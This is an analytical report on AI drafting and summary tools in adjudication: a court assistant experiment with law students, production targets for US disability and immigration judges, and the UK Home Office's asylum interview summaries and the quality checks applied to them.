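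Software first converts the scanned files into text and stores them page by page in a searchable database. For each question, the assistant retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out the quotations and tables needed for the answer. A program then looks for each of these in the original file, replaces it with an exact copy and discards anything it can't find. The model writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation only after this step. The reviewer can click on a citation to open the original page, usually with the passage highlighted.

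The model has to work from passages that the program has already found in the file. If it wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, it could cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, or invent a source. In the column *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, California judge Schwartz (2026) argues that courts need links to the evidence so that they can see what a system reviewed and why it flagged an issue or failed to flag one.

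The program checks that a quotation exists, but not whether it supports the conclusion or whether another page contradicts it. If the search misses a page, the model doesn't receive it. The researchers say such misses were rare in the cases they used for development.

### More accurate and faster reviews

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, taking up to ten minutes per case, and marked every requirement as satisfied or not. Both groups had the same checklist and the full case files.

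The first version of the paper reported that students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The revised version, which uses slightly fewer cases, reports a 6.0% gain in accuracy and the same gain in speed. The table gives the revised results for 204 case reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Accuracy of assistant alone | Time saved |
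|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within four years | 32 | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
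| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The students' average accuracy rose from about 88.4% to 93.7%. This was only a 6% gain because they were already right most of the time, but the number of mistakes fell by almost half. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) says the tool can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%, but those are the best statistically reliable results for single requirements in the first version, where the averages were about 42% and 26%.

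Students saved the most time on the first three requirements, where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. Checking a date on a cited page takes much less time than finding it. The time savings for the chain of ownership, which needs more reasoning, and for proof of agreement, which is in a predictable place, could both be due to chance.

Most of the mistakes the assistant prevented were unfounded objections to valid claims. Based on the published rates, students without the assistant missed about 22 of the 89 defects and raised about 144 unfounded objections, while students with it missed about 14 and raised about 76. Fewer unfounded objections would save creditors from refiling valid claims, but the court in the audit had the opposite problem of rejecting almost nothing.

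The assistant did help students catch one kind of defect that directly harms debtors, where creditors request more than they asked for in the complaint. Students without the assistant noticed this 11 times out of 18, and students with the assistant noticed it 17 times. Accuracy on that requirement barely changed, because students with the assistant also raised about five more unfounded objections.

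### When the assistant was wrong

Across the seven requirements, the assistant's recommendations were right about 92.7% of the time. A student who copied all of them would have had the same score, and the students who used the assistant scored slightly higher, at 93.7%. The one-point difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the students were not just following the assistant. The caseworkers in the food assistance experiment always did worse, on average, than they would have by copying.

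The revised paper also reports that students caught most of the wrong recommendations, whereas the physicians in Biro's simulation caught about a third of the wrong drafts. But the students followed some wrong recommendations, including in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. This over-reliance appeared across requirements but affected only a few cases for each. The gains from following correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

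The students must also have overruled some correct recommendations, or they would have beaten the assistant by more. If they caught 60% of the wrong ones, they must have changed about 3.6% of the correct ones to end up with about 6.3% of answers wrong. At those rates, human review would stop improving on the assistant once fewer than about 5.7% of its recommendations were wrong, compared with the actual 7.3%. This threshold is roughly 5% to 6.5% for any catch rate between 50% and 100%. These estimates rely on rounded figures, but they suggest that the assistant's error rate was already close to the threshold.

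Worledge and colleagues included the links so that reviewers could catch the assistant's mistakes, but their experiment doesn't show whether the links caused the students' high catch rate. No group saw recommendations without citations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the links from that of the recommendations. The researchers also don't report how often students opened the cited pages. The students had just been trained and were checking specific facts, which may explain the catch rate equally well.

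Wrong recommendations are also harder to identify with certainty here than in experiments with seeded errors, because the right answer for each case was the majority view of three law students who had labelled it. On the date of last payment, where students gained most, pairs of labellers agreed only 85% of the time. Some of the assistant's apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear file.

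### Highlighting a complaint or summarising it

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, separately tested two kinds of help that drafting tools often combine. They had 206 law students read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Students saw a one-sentence summary written by a model, highlighting in the complaint itself, both or neither. The highlighting was darker on words that had more influence on the model's summary.

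Students without help took an average of 1,338 seconds, and those with only the highlighting took 941, about 30% less. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with only the highlighting, though the evidence for the second difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

Nielsen and colleagues found no sign that highlighting made students read less carefully, though they read faster. Students with highlighting were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of a complaint, wrote equally long explanations and gave similar ratings of the plaintiff's case. In a companion study, highlighting didn't change the share of time that students spent on each part of a complaint. Students with highlighting also did no better on the questions whose answers the model had highlighted, so it isn't clear why highlighting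 saved time.

The summaries had little chance to help because students had to go to the complaint for the details they needed, such as the state in which a company had an address for receiving legal papers. One summary consisted only of a statement that a defendant had wrongfully tried to collect a debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information. A three-page summary that contained the answers might have saved students a lot of time, but it might also have led them to stop reading the complaint.

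If a model highlights the wrong paragraph, the right one is still on the page and the reader may come across it, but a summary that omits the paragraph gives the reader no sign that it exists. A draft with links falls between the two, because the reviewer can go from a sentence to its source but can also accept the sentence without looking. If there are no source references, as in the summaries that UK asylum caseworkers tested, even a reviewer who wants to check has to search for the passage.

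The experiment doesn't test how well people recover from these failures, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two attorneys had rated the model's summary ready to publish (58 out of 100). They collected the data in early 2022 with a model built for legal summaries, so the results are weak evidence about the longer and more fluent text that current models produce.

In an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues, described by Nielsen and colleagues, two legal editors checked model-written summaries against complaints. Shading the words that had influenced the model cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, but highlighting the words that appeared in both the summary and the complaint saved no time. The second method is closer to linking a draft to its source, which is a reason for caution about links. Two editors are too few to settle which method is better,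 but the result suggests that highlighting matching words may be less useful than showing which words influenced the model.

### From law students to court staff

The law students without the assistant caught eight of the 11 major defects in their cases, and those with it caught nine. The court had acted on none of the six major defects in the random sample. These numbers are small and come from different sets of reviews, but they suggest that a checklist, recent training and extra time may explain much of the difference between the students and the court. The students also seem to have been more inclined to reject claims than court staff are.

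Part of the case for the assistant, then, is that it makes a thorough review feasible in the time available. At the average speeds in the experiment, reviewing seven requirements would take about five minutes and 45 seconds without it and four minutes and 15 seconds with it, which is close to the time court staff already have. A shorter limit might increase the benefit if staff without the tool failed to finish. It might also lead staff with the tool to spend less time opening citations, and they would then catch fewer of its mistakes.

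The students worked for one session and had no backlog, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept checking after months of mostly correct recommendations. Court staff also have more experience with these cases, which could help them notice a bad recommendation. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

The questions were unusually easy to turn into a checklist because most were about whether a document, date or amount was in the file and matched another one. The appeals officer reviewing the disability claim could click on the sentence about standing for half an hour and find the same statement in the assessor's report. She still wouldn't know about the specialist's letter on page 112, even though the link was accurate.

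A different instruction could help with that. The tool could search the file for every statement about how long the claimant can stand and show the officer those that conflict, instead of finding support for each sentence in the draft. This would resemble the default assistant, which works from a fixed list of questions and so can flag missing evidence. The search would still have to find page 112, and a quotation can't prove that nothing else in the file is relevant. The officer would also have to decide whether to believe the assessor's report or the specialist's letter, a kind of judgment the law students never had to make.

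## Production targets in US disability and immigration adjudication

Unlike the law students who tested the Stanford assistant, judges who decide disability and immigration cases for the US government have long backlogs, and their agencies have at times told them how many cases to finish in a year. These judges also worked with staff-written drafts and summary approvals long before language models could write drafts.

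### The judge decides before the writer drafts

When the Social Security Administration denies someone disability benefits, the claimant can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official whose independence federal law protects. The judge studies the file, hears the claimant and often questions a vocational expert, who testifies about which jobs a person with the claimant's limitations could do. The judge then sends written instructions to a decision writer on the agency's staff, who drafts the decision for the judge to sign.

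The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2026), part of its hearings manual, makes the judge solely responsible for analysing the evidence and making the findings, and she can't delegate this to the writer. The judge's instructions to the writer must give the outcome, the evidence for each finding and a function-by-function assessment of what the claimant can still do. They must also identify every medical opinion in the file and, in newer claims, assess how well the evidence supports each one. In the disability appeal, a judge following these rules would have had to address the specialist's letter on page 112 before anyone drafted the decision.

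Because the judge decides and writes her instructions before she sees a draft, the draft can't anchor her initial view, and she can check it against those instructions. An appeals officer who starts from a model's draft has nothing of her own to check it against. The protection is weaker when a hurried judge writes only that the claim fails and the assessor is persuasive, because the writer then has to find the reasons and the judge later reviews someone else's argument. The manual tells judges to avoid instructions that lack a sufficient rationale. The Social Security Administration's *Writing the Decision* (2017) requires the judge to proofread the drafted decision carefully to verify dates and similar details, which she could do without reopening the file.

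Sometimes the winning side supplies wording for the decision, as prosecutors did in Harris County. The Social Security Administration's *Use of Language Supplied by Claimants and Representatives* allowed this for decisions entirely in the claimant's favour, if they reflected the judge's "conscientious and independent judgment". According to the agency's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*, the practice was meant to ease the growing workload of writing decisions. It also made awards easier to produce than refusals, because no one had offered text for a refusal.

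The agency even separates a judge's approval of a decision from the signature on it. Greeman Toomey's *Administrative Law Judge Conducts Hearing but Is Unavailable to Issue Decision*, a law firm's copy of another part of the manual, covers judges who approve a final draft and then die, retire or fall ill for 20 days or more. The chief judge of the hearing office signs for them, which gives legal force to a decision made by the judge who approved the draft.

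### From a yearly target to hours per case

In October 2007, the agency's chief administrative law judge set a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient decisions" a year for each judge. Posner (2015), a federal appeals judge, recounts in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* that 56% of the judges were deciding fewer than 500 at the time.

The table converts yearly targets into time per case by dividing a judge's working hours by the number of cases. It assumes 1,800 hours a year, or 225 eight-hour days, after subtracting weekends, holidays, leave and training. It also covers immigration judges, who have had their own targets.

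| Cases a year | Where the figure comes from | Cases per working day | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Social Security goal, lower end | 2.2 | 3 h 36 min |
| 560 | Immigration judges, lowest number not rated unsatisfactory (2018) | 2.5 | 3 h 13 min |
| 700 | Social Security goal, upper end; immigration judges' target (2018) | 3.1 | 2 h 34 min |
| 958 | Immigration judges' average (2024) | 4.3 | 1 h 53 min |

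With 1,600 hours, the two ends of the Social Security goal would allow 3 hours 12 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes.

That time has to cover everything except the writing. Suppose the hearing takes 45 minutes, the instructions 30 and the check of the draft 15. The judge then has 126 minutes to read the file at 500 cases a year and 64 minutes at 700. At the average adult's reading speed and 250 words a page, she could read about 120 pages at the lower target and 61 at the higher. If she read the 140-page file straight through, she would have time to reach the specialist's letter on page 112 only at the lower target.

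Disability files commonly run to several hundred pages, and 500 pages would take nearly nine hours to read at that speed. Medical records are repetitive, so a judge can reasonably skim, and an easy case leaves more time for a hard one. But a judge who meets the goal can't read most long files in full, so she has to choose which parts to read or rely on someone else's choice.

### The judges' lawsuit

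The judges' union and three judges sued the agency in 2013. They argued that the goal was really an illegal quota, and that some judges, to save time, awarded benefits they might otherwise have refused (Ohlemacher, 2013, *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*). A claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, so the judge can justify an award less thoroughly than a refusal.

The union had little direct evidence that judges awarded benefits just to clear cases faster. Its president, Randall Frye, said he had never done so and couldn't name a judge who had, according to a Courthouse News column. His answer doesn't settle the matter, since few judges would tell a colleague they had done it.

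The judges lost before any court had examined how the target affected their decisions. Posner held that the law protecting their independence doesn't cover the incidental effects of a genuine production target. He compared a judge to a poultry worker who leaves more bits of bone in the chicken when the line speeds up. The work gets worse, but nobody has interfered with the worker's independence. He would have taken a different view if the agency had set the target to increase awards, and he thought a 15-minute limit on hearings might deny claimants due process.

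Judge Ripple agreed with the result but was less comfortable with the reasoning. He thought officials could burden judges heavily enough to impair their decisions, and that this could violate the Constitution even if the judges had no remedy in court. Neither opinion found the target harmless, and Posner accepted, for the sake of argument, that it lowered the quality of decisions. He ruled that this didn't make it unlawful.

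### Very fast judges

Posner also mentions evidence that the judges who decided the most cases awarded benefits in a larger share of them. This fits the union's account, but generous judges may be faster because awards take less work. The evidence covers only outcomes, so someone would have to review the files to show that judges awarded benefits to claimants who didn't qualify.

The best-known fast judge was David Daugherty, who sat in Huntington, West Virginia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2011 that he had decided 1,284 cases in the 2010 fiscal year and awarded benefits in all but four. If he worked 1,800 hours that year, he spent an average of 1 hour 24 minutes on each case. A lawyer, Eric Conn, was also paying him, and Daugherty took on Conn's clients' cases and always approved them. In 2017 Daugherty pleaded guilty to receiving illegal gratuities. He had accepted more than $609,000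 in cash over about 3,100 cases. Conn's firm had also filled in medical assessment forms in advance for doctors to sign.

Daugherty awarded benefits because he was bribed, so his case is poor evidence that targets make honest judges careless. It is better evidence that counting decisions reveals little about their quality. He finished almost twice as many cases as the upper end of the goal, so he would have ranked among the agency's best judges on output alone.

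The agency's inspector general looked for errors more directly in a 2014 audit, *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates*. Reviewers re-examined a sample of awards by 44 judges who decided unusually many cases and approved an unusually high share of them. The inspector general estimated that these judges had wrongly awarded benefits in about 24,900 cases over seven years, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Because the judges were selected for both traits, the audit can't separate the effects of speed from those of generosity. It also covered only awards, so it would have missed any benefits that hurried judges wrongly refused.

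### Random quality checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An agency that sets a target can try to protect accuracy by checking a sample of decisions, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did for more than a decade. Staff attorneys draft the Board's decisions and a judge reviews and signs them, so the process resembles the review of model-written drafts. A separate team checked a random sample of about 5% of the signed decisions before the Board issued them.

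In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2020) used the programme's random selection to compare the checked decisions with the rest. If the checks had corrected important errors, veterans should have appealed fewer of the checked decisions, or the court that hears their appeals should have overturned fewer. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

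The Board nevertheless reported that well over 90% of its decisions were accurate, while the court sent back most of those that veterans appealed. Part of this gap arises because veterans tend to appeal the worst decisions, but the quality team also used a narrower definition of error than the court did. The researchers concluded that the programme served to produce a good accuracy figure, which conflicted with finding errors. An agency that combines a throughput target with an accuracy target measured this way could meet both and still sign many wrong decisions.

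### Affirmance without opinion

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews immigration judges' rulings. In 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft tried to clear its backlog by normally assigning each appeal to one member instead of a panel of three. He also expanded the use of affirmance without opinion, a short standard order that upholds a ruling without giving reasons, and cut the Board from 23 members to 11.

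*Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) sets out when a member of the Board of Immigration Appeals may affirm an immigration judge's decision without a written opinion. The member must find that the result was correct, that any errors were harmless, and that the issues are either clearly settled by precedent or too slight to need a written opinion. The judge's decision then becomes the agency's final decision. The order would be the same whether the member had checked every page of the record or read only the last paragraph of the ruling.

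A study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association (2003) found that the Board ruled for the immigrant in about one appeal in four before the 2002 changes and about one in ten afterwards. The kinds of appeals in the backlog might explain some of this drop, and the figures can't show which of the new refusals were wrong.

Much of the work then moved to the federal courts. The share of the Board's decisions that people challenged there rose from about 5% before the changes to about 25%, according to Palmer, Yale-Loehr and Cronin (2005). In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Posner wrote that his court had wholly or partly overturned the Board in 40% of the 136 immigration petitions it decided on the merits in a year. The figure was 18% in other civil cases where the government was defending a ruling in its favor.

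This is stronger evidence of error than the drop in successful appeals, because judges had examined the individual cases. But it comes from a single court, and from people who thought their cases worth pursuing. A court may also overturn a decision because the agency explained it badly, even if the outcome was right. Without the same data for the years before 2002, the figure doesn't measure how many errors the new procedure added.

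Pressure to decide quickly seems to have pushed the two systems in opposite directions. In disability hearings, an award was quicker to justify than a denial, while the immigration board's quickest option was to uphold the ruling under appeal, which had usually gone against the immigrant. If a model writes the draft decision, officials can finish fastest by accepting it. A throughput target would then push them towards accepting both wrong awards and wrong refusals.

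### The 700-case quota for immigration judges

Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, got individual targets in October 2018. A judge had to finish at least 700 cases a year for a "satisfactory" rating, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. TheBlaze's *Department of Justice sets new quotas for immigration judges to clear backlog* (2018) reports that fewer than 560 cases counted as unsatisfactory and 560 to 700 as needing improvement. The average judge then finished 678 cases a year, which was below the satisfactory level.

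The department dropped the individual targets in October 2021. In a later memorandum, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, the acting head of the immigration courts argued that critics of the targets had been wrong (Owen, 2025). She pointed out that 735 judges completed 704,514 cases in the 2024 fiscal year, about 958 each, without any such quota. She added that the true average was probably higher, because the 735 included managers who seldom heard cases.

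Owen's figures are good evidence that judges could reach 700 completed cases, but not that they decided those cases well. A case counts as completed once it has a final order, so a removal order against someone who missed the hearing counts as much as a contested asylum claim that took a full day. Owen writes that nearly all judges used to get the highest rating despite wide differences in ability, and that these ratings were a poor guide to quality. The department therefore had no good measure of whether the decisions were right, even though it had an exact count of completed cases.

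### The rules in 2026

Owen's memorandum sets targets for whole courts and doesn't bring back individual quotas "at the present time". For example, courts should complete 95% of cases within 60 days if the person is in detention and within a year if not, and finish 95% of full hearings on the first date set for them. Eight of the nine targets are about timing and the ninth is about keeping accurate and complete records, so none measures whether a decision was right. A lawyer interviewed for The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'* called the targets unachievable for understaffed courts.

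Judges may feel pressure to work quickly even without a personal quota. Tsankov (2026), in *The Dismantling of Justice*, writes that the government fired, forced out or pushed into resigning more than 200 of her former colleagues within about a year, many without a meaningful explanation. As a former president of the judges' union, she is hardly neutral, but a judge who doesn't know why colleagues lost their jobs might well decide that low output is risky.

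AP's *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes a day in Harlingen, Texas, when one judge had about 90 cases scheduled. Most took less than five minutes, but these were preliminary hearings, so that was not the total time she would spend on a claim. She refused to give a Colombian man who had submitted more than 1,500 pages of evidence time to collect more. At the reading speed used above, reading his file would take about 26 hours, almost 14 times the 2024 average of 1 hour 53 minutes per case.

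Courts have also cut the time many people get to prepare from about six months to little more than one. AP reports unprecedented rates of missed hearings, deportation orders and asylum claims treated as abandoned. Some of the immigrants affected probably had valid claims, but nobody weighed the evidence, so there is no way to tell from the orders how many.

In February 2026, the government issued an interim rule under which the Board of Immigration Appeals (BIA) would dismiss every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within ten days to consider it. The federal court in Washington struck down this part of the rule in March, a day before it was due to take effect, because the government had skipped the required public consultation. Several provisions were still blocked in June (Sury, 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*). Under the older system, which stayed in place, one member normally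 decides an appeal within 90 days of the record being complete and can affirm without writing an opinion.

A final rule on immigration appeals, published on 17 November, takes effect on 17 December 2026. It adopts the February version with minor changes, according to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026) reports that one Board member will normally dismiss an appeal within 15 days of its arrival unless the full Board votes to hear it. Most people will have ten days to appeal instead of 30, though many asylum cases keep the longer period.

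The older rules required a member who affirmed without opinion to find that the result was correct. The new rule makes dismissal the default and requires no such finding. The Board received 169,538 appeals in the 2026 fiscal year. If 20 members shared them equally, each would have about 13 minutes per appeal, less any time spent on votes of the full Board.

### The case for targets

The department told AP that court delays harm immigrants with valid claims, and the Board's figures support the concern. It completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal year 2026, its most in 20 years according to EOIR (2026), the office that runs the immigration courts and the Board. The Board still had 325,774 appeals waiting, which would take seven years to clear at that rate even if no new ones arrived. In a disability case, a claimant who can't work may have no income until the judge decides.

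An invented example shows how both sides of the argument over production targets can be right. A judge decides 350 cases a year and gets 8% of them wrong. Under a target, she decides 700 and gets 12% wrong. Correct decisions rise from 322 to 616 a year, and wrong ones from 28 to 84. People whose cases would otherwise have waited another year have probably gained, but those whose cases she would have heard anyway now face a higher risk of error.

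Slower judges are not always more accurate. A judge may take longer because she reads more, has harder cases or is badly organised. In the Stanford experiment, students with the assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it. The workers who checked emissions figures spent as long on wrong figures as on correct ones. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look at something that could change the decision.

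Owen argues that almost every trial court system in the country uses performance or completion measures. But a court-wide deadline encourages managers to find more staff or reassign cases, while a personal quota encourages each judge to finish the easy cases first. Under either system, a judge who spends an extra hour finding an error in a draft gets no credit for it unless the agency also measures errors.

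## Interview summaries and drafting tools in the UK asylum system

Asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, also have productivity targets, and since April 2026 the ministry has provided them with model-written summaries of claimants' interviews. A summary doesn't recommend an outcome, but it is still a draft, because the model writes it before the caseworker decides, and the model selects the facts she may read first.

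### What caseworkers decide and what the tools write

A caseworker has to decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. The law requires the caseworker to consider all the material facts, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers. These facts come from the claimant's interview and from information about the country they fled.

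In a hypothetical case, a man tells an interviewer that police detained him after a protest. Near the end of a long interview, he adds that a cousin has threatened to kill him for leaving the family's religion. The caseworker has to assess both dangers, and either might be enough for him to get asylum. If a summary covers the protest but omits the threat, his claim will look weaker and the summary will still seem complete.

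The Home Office uses two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot and answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's country policy notes. Those notes are already summaries, so Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes the tool's answers as "summaries of summaries". Either round of summarising could omit a detail about one region or religious group.

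### Time saved in the 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports small pilots of both tools. Caseworkers with and without each tool logged how long they spent on each case.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
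| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes amounted to a 32% saving, so caseworkers must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without summaries and about 49 with them. With policy search, they saved about 12 minutes before the interview and about 25 when writing the decision. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices based on availability rather than how typical they were.

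In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) notes that the 23 minutes saved came out of the time for reviewing the transcript. He argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary in place of the transcript. This is plausible, but they may instead have skipped a second reading, or read faster because they already knew the outline of the claim. At the average adult's reading speed and 250 words a page, 49 minutes is enough to read about 47 pages. Many transcripts could therefore have been read in full in that time, but a 50-page one would have left no time to read the summary or think about either.

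Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey about the summaries. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42%, or 11 people, said it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* instead reports that less than half said it gave them the "correct information", which is a different and more serious complaint. Six respondents were not fully confident in the summaries. The second phase produced only six survey responses, which the Home Office left out.

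The results for policy search also mostly measure confidence. About 79% of the 39 respondents were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately, and two (5%) were not. The Home Office published no error rate for the tool's answers. However, the tool gives references, and caseworkers have to open the full policy note before relying on it.

### Errors that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists, who also check the quality of caseworkers' decisions, read every interview summary before the pilot used it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. This protected real claimants, but the pilot could not measure how often caseworkers would have noticed the problems themselves, because they never saw the rejected summaries.

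If each logged case had one summary, the specialists removed about 30 summaries. The Home Office could have given these to caseworkers in a separate exercise on closed cases and counted how many the caseworkers corrected. The time saving applies only to summaries that a specialist had already vetted, and it doesn't include the time spent vetting them.

To see whether the tool affected decision quality, the Home Office re-examined a sample from each group. A similar share passed in both, and the assessors attributed none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concludes that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but the pilot was too small to establish this. If about 60% of decisions normally pass, even a review of all 429 logged cases could have missed a difference of about 11 percentage points. Bad summaries were also removed, which would have hidden the harm they could do.

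The government's independent inspector of borders and immigration reported that the quality checks themselves were unreliable (Tuckett 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). Senior caseworkers are supposed to review the technical specialists' assessments of decisions, but only 38% of these reviews were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and the figure was lower the year before, when the summary pilot took place. If the specialists assessed summaries no more reliably than decisions, the true share of bad summaries could have been well above or below 9%.

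The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers who had used the summaries. None felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so, since they didn't replace any stage of the process. But people are poor judges of whether they have been influenced. In Biro's simulation, physicians praised the drafts whose errors they had missed. A summary that helps most caseworkers understand a case probably also has some potential to influence their decisions.

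The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Links like those in the Stanford court assistant would at least have let caseworkers check the summary's statements against the transcript.

### Monitoring since the rollout

The policy search tool became available to all caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both tools use GPT-4o, which is old by current standards.

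Shortly before the summary tool's launch, a member of Parliament asked about error rates. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, replied in *Asylum* by citing only the 2024 pilots. He later told Parliament that the tool had gone live the day before and that the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate it. He also said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. The policy search tool had no standard operating procedure, but Norris said caseworkers had received training and could report problems to an inbox.

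In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. If she reads it all, she has a fair chance of noticing the cousin's threat. But she may read the summary first and then look in the transcript mainly for details of the protest. Reading the transcript first would prevent this, and the summary could still remind her of anything she had forgotten, but she would save much less time.

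Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries between April and July 2026. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article by the immigration law information service EIN, reports that 22% failed a first assessment. Of 56 summaries that went to a second stage, 30 failed again, which is about 15% of the 203 checked. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, a true failure rate anywhere from 10% to 20% would be consistent with the 15% figure.

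Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but they don't establish that the tool got worse, because the specialists used a different test. In the pilot, they could remove a summary for missing information. Illingworth found from the Home Office's replies to information requests that a summary in live use fails only if it isn't useful for understanding the case or scores badly for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score doesn't make it fail. A summary that described the protest accurately and omitted the cousin might therefore pass.

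Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so the estimate assumes one for each of roughly 70,000 cases. If the tool wrote only 20,000, the specialists checked 1%. Open Rights Group's claim that the summaries have "no quality assurance" doesn't account for these checks. But the pilot kept faulty summaries away from caseworkers, and checking such a small sample can't do that. If 150 out of 1,000 summaries are faulty and specialists check three of the 1,000, at least 147 faulty summaries will reach a caseworker.

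Caseworkers reported only seven problems to the summary tool's inbox in its first four months. Even if the tool wrote just 10,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 faulty ones. The Home Office therefore can't use the inbox to measure how often the tool fails. It also can't use the inbox to measure how many faults caseworkers notice, because they may have noticed many more than seven and ignored them.

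Policy search now gets even less monitoring. EIN reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that specialists had stopped testing it. The Home Office plans no independent audit of either tool.

The tools haven't produced an obvious rise in output. Open Rights Group calculated that caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, the mix of claims and the size of the backlog could all have affected these figures, so they don't show that the summaries slowed caseworkers down. They also don't confirm the 23-minute result, which comes from a small pilot.

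### The legal opinion and the government's reply

According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of the tools are probably unlawful. They argue that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence that the law requires her to consider, or base her decision on a factual mistake. The department may also have failed in its duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, their potential for bias and the alternatives before using them. The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and give them the summaries.

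This is advice to a campaign group, not a court's ruling. The argument about overlooked evidence would be much weaker if all caseworkers read the full transcript. The argument for showing claimants the summary depends less on whether they do, because even a careful caseworker can miss something that the claimant would spot at once. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth notes, but they can't see the summary. The man in the example would need only a few minutes, and perhaps an interpreter, to point out that the summary left out his cousin.

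The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. A spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also says that it monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations. This reply answers the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but the barristers are concerned that a caseworker may decide a claim without knowing about a fact the summary omitted.

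The two sides also disagree about whether the Home Office has done enough to prevent discrimination. The Home Office says its equality assessments show that it complies with the law, but critics say outsiders can't judge this because it hasn't published the assessments. Alsherif and Deen add that the department admitted it hadn't followed the government's AI Playbook, a guide to using AI in public services, and referred to the pilots when explaining why. The Playbook came out in February 2025, after the pilots but before either tool's full rollout.

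### Targets for decisions and quality

In 2021, inspectors found that pressure to meet targets was affecting morale and staff turnover in asylum casework, according to *An inspection of asylum casework*, a later report by the borders inspectorate (ICIBI). Managers raised caseworkers' productivity targets again in July 2025, although none of the core decision-making units was meeting its quality target. That target required at least 75% of decisions and interviews to receive one of the top two scores. ICIBI calculated that 54% of decisions did so in the year to October 2025, but the Home Office put the figure at 62%, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile the two.

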